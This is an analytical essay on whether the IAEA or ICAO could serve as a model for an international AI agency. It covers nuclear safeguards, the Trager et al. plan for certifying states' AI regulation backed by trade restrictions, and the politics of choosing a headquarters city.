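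The model agreement's negotiators wanted to burden industry as little as possible. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, must protect commercial secrets and must avoid hampering economic development. A state can reject individual inspectors, although repeated refusals go to the Board. But the negotiators were strict about diversion. The Board can report a state to the Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion took place, even without proof that the state diverted anything.

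In 1967, before anyone had signed the treaty, Japan and the European Community's members without nuclear weapons objected to safeguards that would bind only countries like them, according to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*. The United States eventually opened some of its civil facilities to the agency under an agreement that took effect in 1980. All five recognized nuclear powers now have such "voluntary offer" agreements. Nuclear Engineering International reports that these cover selected facilities and that the five may withdraw material from safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan accept checks only on particular items.

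### One check from declaration to conclusion

If a plant makes reactor fuel from plutonium oxide, the state first declares the plant by completing a questionnaire on its layout, the material it will hold and how that material will flow. The agency uses the answers to divide the plant into "material balance areas", zones where staff can measure everything that enters and leaves.

The operator then keeps accounts, takes stock at intervals, and reports through the national authority. For each zone the agency works out the material unaccounted for:

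material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If the zone started with 100 kg of plutonium, received 40 kg and shipped 50 kg, it should hold 90 kg. If the stocktaking shows 89.5 kg, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. Small differences are normal, because material sticks to pipes and filters and no measurement is exact. The inspectors have to judge whether these causes explain the gap.

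The IAEA measures the danger from nuclear material in "significant quantities". Its safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The glossary also estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
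|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from pure compounds; 1–3 months from used fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | As for plutonium |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Inspectors need to come more often when the conversion time is shorter. But Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that a bomb can be made with less than a significant quantity. The US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg of plutonium, half the agency's. If the agency adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Because it is chronically short of money, the choice of figure is political as well as technical.

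Accounts alone are not enough in a large plant. If a plant handled 5,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 0.2 per cent, the uncertainty would be 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. The agency therefore seals containers and installs cameras where material could be moved. If a seal is broken, inspectors know what they need to measure again, although the break by itself does not prove that any material is missing.

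During a visit, inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count items, check seals and review the camera recordings. They also measure some of the material themselves and send samples to laboratories. Known ways to deceive them include dummy fuel assemblies, false shipping records, and material borrowed from another plant until the inspectors have left. At the end, the agency states how much material is unaccounted for in each zone and how accurate that figure is. Each year it then draws a conclusion about the country as a whole.

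### Iraq, North Korea and the Additional Protocol

Routine inspections start from what the state declares. Iraq was a party to the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. The material passed these checks. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had been done at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter.

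In 1993 the agency began a programme to extend its checks to undeclared work. It could introduce some measures under the existing agreements. Others needed new legal authority and became the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol reports on much more than nuclear material, including related research, uranium mines and exports of specialized equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often at a day's notice, and take swabs that may reveal traces of secret processing.

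The protocol is voluntary. Of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements in 2024, 137 also had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. In most of the rest, it could conclude this only for declared material. The European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) also gave the figure as 75 in June 2026, with 63 evaluations still under way.

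In North Korea, by contrast, the agency found the discrepancy but could not do anything about it. In 1992 its samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The agency asked to see two suspected nuclear waste sites, and North Korea refused. In 1993 the Board reported the case to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT the following month and tested a bomb in 2006. Under the model agreement, safeguards last only as long as the state belongs to the treaty. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* lists being ready to return "if and when requested" among the agency's aims.

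The current case is Iran, which had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before American and Israeli air strikes in June 2025, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites* (2026). That contains roughly 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. A year later the agency could not tell its members the stockpile's size or location, as Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog says it has been unable to inspect Iranian facilities* (2026) reported. By then the earlier Security Council resolutions on Iran were back in force, as the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) had stressed to the Board, but they did not get inspectors into the bombed sites.

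The agency acquired its powers slowly: limited inspections in 1957, country-wide accounting in the 1970s and a serious search for hidden facilities after 1997. Siegele notes in *A global agency to oversee AI is a tall order* that it worked from a Vienna hotel until 1979. A new AI agency could copy rules that took the IAEA decades to devise, but it would still have to persuade governments to accept them, and it took a war in Iraq to persuade governments in the nuclear case.

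### Chips as the new uranium

Critics attacked the comparison within weeks of OpenAI's post. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, stressed the differences between the two technologies, and Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, doubted the model for similar reasons. But these differences matter only if they remove something that safeguards depend on: an input that inspectors can count, a manageable number of sites, governments in control of those sites, a rule separating permitted from forbidden use, and a reason for states to join.

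Opinion divides most sharply over whether computing power can be counted the way uranium can. In *Can regulation stop artificial intelligence wiping out humanity?*, published on the day of the 2023 extinction warning, Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, wrote that computing power "isn't as scarce and trackable as uranium ore". He argued that many activities besides AI need powerful computers, and that laptops will eventually match today's supercomputers. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale despite American export controls. On this view, the few companies that dominate chip production have only a temporary lead.

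Belfield thinks that advanced chips are in one respect easier to control than nuclear technology. The sensitive goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips involve far fewer companies. He proposes giving every advanced chip a unique number and entering it in a registry. Auditors would track chips from owner to owner and check at random that they are at their registered locations. Hatz cites a related argument by the researcher Baker, who studied how states verify nuclear arms control and concluded that AI might be no harder to verify than problems the nuclear inspectors have solved, if the effort focuses on hardware and governments develop the methods early.

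Inspectors could count chips, but chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than like uranium itself, because their output depends on how long they run. A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform about 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 per cent of that during training. At that rate, about 32,000 chips would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in 90 days, and about 8,000 would reach it in a year. No fixed number of chips therefore corresponds to 8 kg of plutonium. An agency would need to know how many chips a site has and how they have been used, so the usage checks that Belfield describes are as necessary as the registry.

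Trained models are even harder to account for. Nuclear accounting works because material cannot be copied, so if 8 kg of plutonium is in a secret laboratory, 8 kg is missing from somewhere else. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. Payne illustrated this with a superintelligence carried around on a hard drive. According to Hatz, even Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling AI through chips, acknowledge that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

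### How many sites, and whose

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) objected that AI development was spread over tens of firms and countries. An inspectorate should be able to handle that number, since in 2024 the IAEA's staff covered upwards of 1,300 nuclear facilities and inspected them over 3,000 times in all. Belfield expects international oversight of frontier AI to concentrate on five to ten companies. The largest training run he thinks possible by 2030 would use tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people. Its operator would struggle to hide such a site from the power company or from anyone with satellite images.

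The figures apply to training the largest models from scratch. Payne worried that a large company might get part of the way to a dangerous system, its model might leak, and somebody else might finish the work. Modifying a model takes far less computation than training it, and can happen in places no inspector would think to visit. Data-centre inspections could therefore catch a dangerous project early, but would help little after a leak.

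Another difference, Payne wrote, is that governments controlled the making of bombs, whereas a few companies dominate AI research and outspend even the Pentagon. This objection seems weaker given that private companies also run many nuclear plants. The agency deals with them through their governments, which are responsible for all nuclear material in their jurisdiction. Large technology companies are also subject to the law, and Payne himself mentioned that the European Union had just fined Meta €1.2 billion over its handling of users' data.

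Company secrets are a more serious obstacle, because anyone who copied a model's weights would have the whole product, which is far more than inspectors learn by counting fuel assemblies. The nuclear agency's model safeguards agreement offers a partial answer by letting a state require inspectors to study sensitive design documents on its premises and take nothing away. An AI agency could test models at the company's site on the same terms. Companies and their governments would still have to trust the inspectors' computers and probably the inspectors themselves.

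### Permitted and forbidden use

Nuclear safeguards have a narrow purpose, which is to check whether anyone has taken nuclear material for weapons. AI has no equivalent test. AI Frontiers calls AI a general-purpose technology that armies and businesses use for much the same tasks, and contrasts it with the bomb, which a state either has or does not have. Each improvement in AI brings some further advantage, so there is no obvious point at which ordinary use becomes forbidden. Payne argued that an agency could not regulate superintelligence because nobody had an agreed definition of it.

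The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is also partly a convention. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, and negotiators set the threshold for highly enriched uranium at 20 per cent although nothing changes suddenly at that level. States could also draw lines for AI by agreement. Hatz cites Hickey, who concluded from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that engineers should make permitted and restricted systems easier to tell apart. That might be feasible for military AI.

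Safeguards against diversion would not help with a commercial model that is dangerous in the hands of ordinary customers, or that fails in ways its developer did not foresee. These are safety problems, like an accident at a nuclear power station, and the IAEA has weak powers over safety. Under its Statute, its safety standards bind its own operations and the projects it assists, but apply elsewhere only if a state asks. People who want an "IAEA for AI" to stop companies releasing unsafe models therefore want it to have a power that the IAEA does not have over reactors.

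### A reason to join

Both the Statute and the NPT offered states something in return for inspections. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would similarly offer them access to advanced chips. Hatz describes two similar plans. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would have states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and jointly restrict exports to countries outside the group. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+" that would allow a limited spread of advanced AI under agreed norms. They also warn that a club of technologically advanced states could deepen divisions between countries, a complaint also made about the NPT.

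A reward is worth something only if states cannot get it elsewhere. AI Frontiers compares the nuclear regime to an export cartel and argues that AI has no input a cartel could withhold. If freely available models are good enough for most business and military purposes, governments will care less about access to the best chips. This is a fair objection to rewarding countries with chips if they are content to stay behind the frontier, but an inspectorate would worry least about those countries.

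The larger problem is that the NPT put the heaviest duties on states without the dangerous technology and largely excused those that had it. An AI agency would need to put the heaviest duties on the states that have the technology. In 2023 the leading AI companies were mostly American. If an agreement treated the United States and China as the NPT treats its nuclear powers, inspectors could see nearly everything worth inspecting only if those two countries volunteered it. The threat of losing chips could put little pressure on the United States, where Nvidia designs them, and it gives China a reason to build up its own chip industry.

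Payne thought the rivalry between such states was probably insurmountable, because each fears what the other might develop and so has a reason to cheat. He described nuclear arms control as a form of victors' justice. In Hatz's account, Boudreaux and colleagues are slightly more hopeful. They argue that the NPT became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. A similar AI agreement would have to wait until the major powers agreed on what stability meant and saw a benefit in restraint.

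The Baruch Plan failed soon after the bombing of Hiroshima, and the IAEA was not founded until twelve years after the bombing. This history gives limited support to the common criticism that the comparison fails because AI has had no Hiroshima to unite governments.

Hatz defends the comparison on other grounds, arguing that much of its value does not depend on the technologies being alike. Nuclear history provides concepts for thinking about rivalry, warnings from failed plans, and evidence that governments once seriously considered proposals as radical as international ownership. This is all true, but it justifies studying the IAEA rather than copying it. Hatz also reports that many researchers think no single existing institution should serve as the template, and that several would combine parts of different ones. AI Frontiers goes further and recommends setting aside the nuclear model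 in favour of bodies that set standards for technologies already in wide use, such as the aviation agency ICAO.

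## How the aviation agency works, and the plan to certify states

ICAO, the Montreal agency that AI Frontiers recommends as a better model than the IAEA, sets aviation standards and checks whether governments apply them. It cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline, so enforcement falls to other governments, which can refuse entry to airlines from a country that supervises them badly. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar system for AI, in which an international body would certify countries and governments would trade in AI only with certified countries.

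### Standards that a government may decline

ICAO's founding treaty is the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), known as the Chicago Convention. Under its first article, every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory, so ICAO has no airspace of its own to police. The convention applies only to civil aircraft, not to aircraft in military, customs or police service, but governments promise to have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for these state aircraft.

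ICAO says it manages more than 12,000 standards, recommended practices and procedures, in 19 annexes to the convention and six further sets of procedures. A panel of technical experts usually drafts a new standard. ICAO's Air Navigation Commission reviews the draft, and the member states comment on it before it goes to the Council, where 36 of the 193 members sit.

According to an ICAO chart, the Council then adopts the standard if two-thirds support it, and governments have three months to register disapproval. Unless a majority do so, the standard takes effect about four months after adoption and applies four months after that. Because governments that don't respond are counted as consenting, a standard is much easier to change than a treaty that every member must ratify again.

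A government that cannot or will not meet an ICAO standard may keep its own rule, but Article 38 of the convention obliges it to notify ICAO immediately of the difference, according to ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*. The duty does not extend to recommended practices. If a standard required pilots to rest for ten hours between flights and a country required only eight, the country would report the two-hour difference and could keep its rule. Disclosure may have no consequences for a country whose airlines never fly abroad. When a country's aircraft do land abroad, the countries receiving them have to rely on its rules, so they need to know how those rules differ from the standard.

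### What the auditors examine

ICAO's auditors examine how a state supervises aviation, covering five areas of regulation, including aviation law and operating instructions, and three areas of implementation, including licensing and the resolution of safety problems. They can record a "significant safety concern" if a state may be unable to oversee its airlines, airports, aircraft or air navigation services properly. ICAO can also issue mandatory requests for information about a particular part of a state's oversight, and it publishes each state's level of compliance.

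Such a finding can embarrass a country, but it can also lead others to help. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there with ICAO staff to train officials, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. ICAO later announced that the country had resolved the concern.

Trager and colleagues say the penalties come from national law. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether other countries meet ICAO standards. If a country does not, the FAA can prohibit that country's airlines from operating in the United States. It assesses the country's ability to supervise airlines rather than each airline, so a well-run airline can be barred because of its government's failings. The European Union has related rules, including a list of airlines that may not fly there. China accepts foreign flight crew licences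 only if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum.

Governments can also act without waiting for an audit. In 2015 Britain stopped all flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt after a Russian charter flight from the airport crashed in the Sinai desert. A senior British aviation safety official told Trager and colleagues that other countries may consider such a decision when making their own. In these cases, ICAO investigates and suggests how the country subject to the restrictions can regain other countries' confidence.

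As evidence that the system works, Trager and colleagues cite a fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Aircraft, engines and navigation also improved greatly, so the figures cannot show how much ICAO contributed. They also cite a more useful study of international treaties, Hoffman and colleagues (2022), which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects.

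### An organization that certifies governments

The proposed body is the International AI Organization (IAIO). *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had used the name for a body that would begin as a forum for policy debates and take on more regulatory work if governments supported it. Trager and his eleven co-authors, who worked at universities, research institutes and Microsoft, wanted an organization with a definite task from the start. One co-author, Anka Reuel, had called for an international agency in The Economist that April.

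Under the proposed method, called jurisdictional certification, the international body would certify a state's regulation, not individual companies or products. To pass, a state would have to write the agreed minimum standards into its law and show that it could reliably enforce them. To assess enforcement, auditors could follow the example of the Financial Action Task Force, which rates countries on eleven outcomes related to money laundering and terrorist financing.

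Trager and colleagues sketch what the standards might require of a state's licensing law:

- A developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than, for example, 10^24 operations. Before training began, it would tell the national regulator about the data, the training procedure and the hardware. The company or an outside party would assess the risks, and the regulator would control access to the finished model.
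- Companies that train models above a certain size would need a licence of their own, which would depend on their security and their past compliance.
- Operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies. They would account for every such chip they bought and report customers who trained frontier models.

The two figures are fairly consistent, since a centre with 1,000 leading chips from 2023 would need about a month to perform 10^24 operations. However, that threshold is low. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4 took 20 times as many operations.

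The IAIO's staff would normally have no contact with the companies. National regulators would inspect them, which would keep their technical secrets within the country. This is the main difference from the inspectorate that OpenAI had proposed three months earlier. A small state that could not afford a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf, but would still have to impose any penalties itself. Monitoring by the IAIO might also make the state's assurances more believable. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, once compared his inspectors to a lift company, and remarked that a notice from the building's owner would be less credible.

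### Trade as the penalty

A participating state would ban imports of AI products unless every country in the supply chain was certified. It could also refuse to export chips, models and other AI inputs to uncertified countries. Each state would act under its own trade law, so neither measure would require a treaty giving the IAIO special powers.

Each state decides whether to adopt these restrictions in the weaker form of the plan, while in the stronger form adopting them is a condition of its own certificate. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, makes the import ban one of the standards and the export ban a possible addition. International penalties often fail because each government hopes that another will take on the burden of imposing them. Under the stronger form, a government that did nothing would lose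 its certificate, so governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules. Trager and colleagues report that similar requirements have worked well in parts of maritime regulation, but admit that an agreement with this condition would be harder to launch.

Bans of this kind could conflict with world trade law. According to Trager and colleagues, a World Trade Organization panel would weigh the importance of the public interest at stake, how much the measure serves it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative is reasonably available. They think controls based on international standards would probably pass if they reduced the risks from AI. A broad ban would be hard to defend on the question of milder alternatives. If it kept out a harmless translation program because the country of origin had no licensing law for frontier models, the exporter could reply that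 the importing state could have tested the program instead.

### State A fails its audit

Suppose state A exports AI products and buys all its advanced chips abroad. State B makes those chips and is A's largest customer, while state C is a smaller customer. A has passed a licensing law, but its regulator has three employees and has never refused a licence. The IAIO therefore declines to certify A.

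Let the loss of B's market cost A $2 billion a year, the loss of C's market $1 billion, and the lack of new chips another $2 billion. A proper regulator, and the delays it would cause for A's companies, would cost $3 billion a year. These figures are invented, but the rule they illustrate is general. If A's government looks only at the money, it complies when

cost of complying < lost sales in B + lost sales in C + harm from lack of chips

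Much then depends on C.

| What C does | A's yearly loss | A's cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| Bars A's products and withholds chips | $5 billion | Comply for $3 billion |
| Buys A's products but withholds chips | $4 billion | Comply for $3 billion |
| Buys A's products and resells B's chips to A | $2 billion | Hold out |

C is tempted to cheat because it would earn money selling chips to A and get A's products cheaply. Existing export-control groups have a "no undercut" policy, which stops a buyer from shopping around for a willing exporter. Under the stronger form of the plan, C would also lose its own certificate if it cheated, and with it the right to sell AI products to B. C would then cheat only if trade with A was worth more than trade with B.

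The trade restrictions harm many people who had no part in A's failure. Even A's most careful AI company loses its foreign customers. A carmaker in A may lose its foreign customers too if it designed its cars with a local model, because the ban covers goods whose supply chains include AI from A. Customers in B and C pay more or make do with worse products, and B's chipmaker loses sales. These losses begin at once, while A can keep using the chips it already has and the shortage affects it more with each new generation of chips. B and C therefore need patience, especially since A would need time to hire inspectors and pass a second audit even if it gave in immediately.

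A's companies would have good reason to press their government to comply. But a government that sees its AI industry as a matter of national security may consider compliance a much greater loss than $3 billion. In that case, the trade restrictions would reduce A's sales without changing its law.

The careful company's complaint supports certifying products. *Position* (2026), a paper on common technical standards for AI, proposes something like a nutrition label that would accompany an AI system across borders and list its bias, energy consumption and data sources. With such a label, A's careful company could distinguish itself from the others. B would still need someone it trusted to verify the label, since it has just learned that it cannot trust A's regulator. The paper also warns that standards can shut out small companies and those from poorer countries, which have less capacity to handle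 regulation. The IAIO's offer to monitor companies for small states would relieve those states' governments of some of that burden, but not the companies.

### A supplier too large to shut out

The example changes if A is the largest AI supplier. B and C would then deprive themselves of the best AI products, and if A also designed the chips, B and C would have none to withhold from it. The United States was roughly in this position. It produced 16 significant machine-learning systems in 2022, twice as many as Britain, which came second.

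Trager and colleagues try to give such a state reasons to join, and do not claim that the others could coerce it. Its regulator would keep control over its companies, which would face consistent rules abroad. The organization's board could reserve seats for the states most advanced in AI, as the IAEA's does for nuclear technology. Companies under strict rules at home also tend to want the same rules for their foreign competitors, which may be why American industry supported the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

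The paper acknowledges weaknesses in the plan. The great powers had a common interest in safe aviation and in keeping nuclear weapons from other states, but their interests in AI diverge. Some might also use the IAIO to learn about their rivals' companies. If a key state left the stronger form of the agreement, others might follow until only the weaker form remained, "if it survived at all". The departure of a few large markets could be enough to cause this.

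The arguments for joining are reasonable, but they leave open the practical question of what happens if the leading state refuses. *Position* still describes the United States as having no comprehensive federal AI statute, only sectoral rules, state initiatives and voluntary guidance. A country with only these could not pass an audit that required the licences described above. The United States is one of the main enforcers of ICAO's standards in aviation, but under the IAIO plan it would start without a certificate.

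The other states could still certify one another and apply the standards to the AI they trained themselves. Trager and colleagues suggest beginning with a small group in any case, alongside talks among all countries. Such a group would leave the most capable models unregulated unless it was prepared to do without them.

### Armies and private use

Trager and colleagues exclude from their plan AI built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes such as the armed forces or intelligence. The Chicago Convention has a similar exclusion for state aircraft. They wanted to start with civilian AI because agreement was possible there, whereas arms control is slow and often fails, and because most frontier work was civilian. In 2022 American companies invested about $47 billion in AI and the federal government about $3 billion. Trager and colleagues also expected civilian rules to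 influence military AI indirectly, because armies use civilian technology and suppliers, and because monitoring methods tested on companies might later be used in arms treaties.

The exclusion would, however, let a government avoid licensing its most capable project by transferring it from a company to the defence ministry. National AI laws have the same gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it covers, and that the rules that apply instead are often unpublished. Auditors could not certify these rules without access to them.

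In a certified state, the licence applies to the training of a model and to the data centre, so a company would need one even if only its own staff used the model. If a model never left an uncertified state, foreign customs officers could not stop it, and only the restrictions on chips would affect it.

The ban on goods made with the help of uncertified AI is meant to reach some of this use, but it would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can identify an aircraft by its registration number, but they cannot tell from a new drug or car which model helped to design it. Trager and colleagues point to forestry, where certified traders record each change of ownership so buyers can trace wood to its source, and to new ways of marking digital files. They acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further.

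### Thirty-two months for a standard

ICAO typically takes about two years to adopt a proposed standard, which then applies after another eight months. If the computation behind leading models doubles every six months, as Blair and Hague estimated, it would grow about fortyfold in those 32 months. Even in aviation, countries can have trouble meeting the dates from which certain standards apply, and a paper for ICAO's Assembly asked the Council to find out why.

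Trager and colleagues reply that the IAIO need not be a UN agency. As an independent non-profit organization or a public-private partnership, it could revise its standards regularly, as the International Accounting Standards Board does, and national regulators could implement the changes quickly. This would make the IAIO faster but less legitimate. ICANN, the private body that administers internet domain names, is effective, but governments that want more influence often object that it lacks legitimate oversight.

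Ho and colleagues suggest that smaller groups of leading or allied states could deal with urgent risks first, although it may then be harder to persuade other countries to join later. A simpler remedy, which the IAIO's design also allows, is to keep fast-changing details out of the international standard. The standard could require every state to set a compute threshold and review it twice a year, but let national regulators choose the number. States would then have to tolerate some differences between thresholds, and a government could set a high one to favour its own companies.

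The IAIO also needs to know what the leading companies can do in order to write a good standard, and they may not want to tell it. Trager and colleagues give the example of a new algorithm that makes training ten times as efficient. The compute threshold should then fall, but explaining why might reveal the discovery. They propose letting a state recommend a standard without giving the technical reason, much as intelligence services share findings with the IAEA without revealing their sources. Other governments would have to take the recommendation on trust, and might suspect that it was meant to hold back their companies. Some standards can be written without knowing a company's secrets, such as a required test of whether a model will give instructions for a terrorist attack.

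In August 2023 the twelve researchers hoped that the coming summit would set milestones and that governments would agree on the organization's structure within six months. There was some precedent for this speed, since 52 governments had negotiated the Chicago Convention in about a month. But those governments did not have to agree on technical standards at the same time, and the researchers likewise separated the IAIO's structure from the content of its rules.

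Researchers have since begun to measure whether countries could take part in such a scheme. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses, among other things, whether a country's accreditation body has signed an international mutual recognition arrangement, and whether compliance reviews or market-access rules cover AI services from abroad. Most of these criteria concern what a country does alone or with chosen partners, and a poor score does not close any market.

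### The nuclear and aviation models compared

The two agencies differ most in who decides on the penalty. One veto in the Security Council can block economic sanctions for a nuclear breach, whereas each government decides for itself which airlines may enter its airspace. No other state can veto that decision, but there is no guarantee that enough governments will close their markets. The IAIO would have the same weakness, which the stronger form of the plan is meant to reduce.

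| | IAEA | ICAO | Proposed IAIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is checked | States, through their nuclear material and sites | States, through their aviation laws and regulators | States, through their AI laws and regulators |
| Who does the checking | The agency's inspectors | ICAO's auditors; some governments add their own assessments | The IAIO's auditors; national regulators check the companies |
| Sanction | Loss of nuclear assistance; referral to the Security Council | Published findings; other states may bar the country's airlines | No certificate; other states restrict AI imports and possibly chip exports |
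| Main exemption | Weapons programmes of the five recognized nuclear powers | Military, customs and police aircraft | Military and intelligence AI |

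## Where the body would sit: the case for London and the objections

Trager and colleagues designed an International AI Organization that could have had its offices in almost any city, because its members would have enforced its rules through their own trade laws. British ministers in June 2023 started with the location and argued for London. The strength of their case depends partly on what a country gains by hosting an international organization, and on which powers the members keep wherever it is based.

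### What a headquarters agreement settles

A headquarters agreement is a treaty between an organization and its host country on premises, immunities, staff and visas. The United Nations signed one with the United States in 1947 for its seat in New York. American law applies inside the headquarters district, and American courts have jurisdiction there, unless the agreement provides otherwise. But the UN may make its own regulations for the district, and these override conflicting American law. If the two sides disagree about whether the UN was entitled to make a regulation, the regulation stays in force until they settle the dispute.

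American police and officials may enter the district on duty only with the Secretary-General's consent. In return, the UN must prevent the district from becoming a refuge for people avoiding arrest. The United States must provide police protection around the site. If electricity or water runs short, it must treat the UN's needs as equal to those of its own essential agencies.

An AI agency that tested models would need the rule on entry more than most organizations. A foreign company would be very unlikely to lend its model's weights to an office in London if British officials could enter with a warrant and copy them. The rule would not protect the weights from British or foreign spies.

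A host that agrees to these terms cannot evict the organization. The UN's headquarters can leave New York only if the UN decides to move, and the United States can then require the UN to sell its property there at a fair price.

The UN's headquarters agreement with the United States doesn't give the country an extra vote. Its veto in the Security Council comes from the UN Charter and would remain if the UN moved to Geneva. Hosting the IAEA in Vienna doesn't give Austria a special place on the agency's Board of Governors. The members control the budget, the rules and the choice of director. If Britain had wanted authority over a global AI body, it would have had to negotiate that in the founding agreement, separately from its offer to host.

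### The visa for Yasser Arafat

A host's strongest means of pressure is control over who enters the country. Under the New York agreement, the United States may not obstruct travel by members' representatives, UN officials, experts on UN missions, accredited journalists or anyone else the UN invites on official business. This applies however bad relations are between the governments concerned. The United States must also issue any visas these people need promptly and free of charge.

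In November 1988 the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), which had observer status at the UN, requested a visa for its chairman, Yasser Arafat, to take part in the General Assembly. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, refused it on national security grounds. His department argued that Congress had accepted the UN headquarters agreement only on condition that the United States could bar foreigners "in order to safeguard its own security".

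The UN's Legal Counsel pointed out in reply that the agreement contained no such condition, in a statement reproduced in the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (1988). Congress had put the condition in the American law that approved the agreement, and the UN had disputed since 1953 that the condition was binding internationally. Even that law made an exception for the headquarters district, its immediate surroundings and the route there from abroad, and Arafat had not asked to go anywhere else.

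The UN did accept one limit, which Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld had agreed to in talks in 1953. The host could exclude someone if clear and convincing evidence showed that the trip was a cover for activities against its security. The State Department did not allege this of Arafat. It also had not consulted the Secretary-General before refusing him, though American representatives had promised Hammarskjöld that it would in serious cases.

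The American delegate had argued earlier that her country had refused visas on "rare occasions" to protect its security, and that the UN had acquiesced several times since 1954. The Legal Counsel denied that the UN had acquiesced, and said it had merely not insisted when the government requesting the visa had dropped the matter. His argument was stronger, at least on the wording of the two texts, but Arafat still had no visa.

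The agreement sends unsettled disputes to three arbitrators, but the debate on Palestine was only weeks away. The Assembly voted instead to hold it in Geneva. The Los Angeles Times' *Arafat Speaks Today; Security Tight* called the move unprecedented. The American diplomat Herbert Okun defended the refusal as a "justifiable decision" but said the United States would attend (Los Angeles Times, 1988). Inter Press Service has since reported on the advocacy group DAWN's criticism of later American refusals, which revived the idea of meeting in Geneva.

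A host country's control over visas matters more for an inspectorate or a laboratory than for a forum where ministers meet twice a year. Suppose an AI agency in London invited the head of a Chinese laboratory to explain a training run, and Britain refused her a visa. The agency could protest or go to arbitration. It could also hold the meeting in another country, which would be inconvenient but would work. Moving a meeting would not help a Chinese engineer who was refused a visa for a permanent post in the agency's London testing team, because the job would require being there every day.

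### Jobs, prestige and access

Local people tend to get many of the jobs at international organizations. More than 4,000 people work for those based in Vienna, and about a third are Austrian, according to Virtual Vienna's *International Organisations*. An AI body in London would probably have hired from Google DeepMind and the British universities, especially at first, when it needed people who could start within weeks. These recruits would have owed their loyalty to the organization, but they would have brought British habits and acquaintances with them.

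Hosting also brings publicity. *Vienna*, an official Austrian page, puts a value of 100 million euros on the publicity from the Iran nuclear talks that ended in the city in 2015 and the Syria talks that followed. That figure depends heavily on how publicity is valued. The drawbacks are easier to identify. Michaels (1971), in *Host Nation Agreements*, lists lost tax revenue, extra security and infringements on the host's sovereignty. Austria also lets the UN use the main complex in Vienna on a 99-year lease for a symbolic rent of one schilling a year.

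The host government's informal access to the organization is harder to measure. Its officials can meet staff at short notice, while a small, distant country may have one diplomat covering several organizations. The host's officials are likely to hear of problems early and know whom to call, which probably gives them some influence over drafts and appointments. Informal access does not help much once governments have taken firm positions and the matter goes to a vote.

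### Why the IAEA went to Vienna

In March 1956 Austria, which had only recently regained its independence, began asking UN members to support Vienna as the IAEA's seat. In May the American diplomat Elbrick advised his superiors that Vienna was far in the lead (*Austrian Interest in Selection of Vienna as Permanent Site for IAEA*, 1956). The Soviet Union, India and many Western European countries supported it, and the Latin American governments seemed to be waiting to see what Washington would do. Geneva was the only other serious candidate.

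Supporters of Geneva could point to its technical facilities. But Elbrick warned in a memorandum for the US State Department that an American campaign against Vienna would probably fail and would do considerable political damage. He listed the arguments the Austrian ambassador was likely to make: the United States had invested more than a billion dollars in Austria since the war; if it opposed Vienna, the Soviet Union could claim that the West had abandoned the country; and Austria, unlike Switzerland, belonged to the UN.

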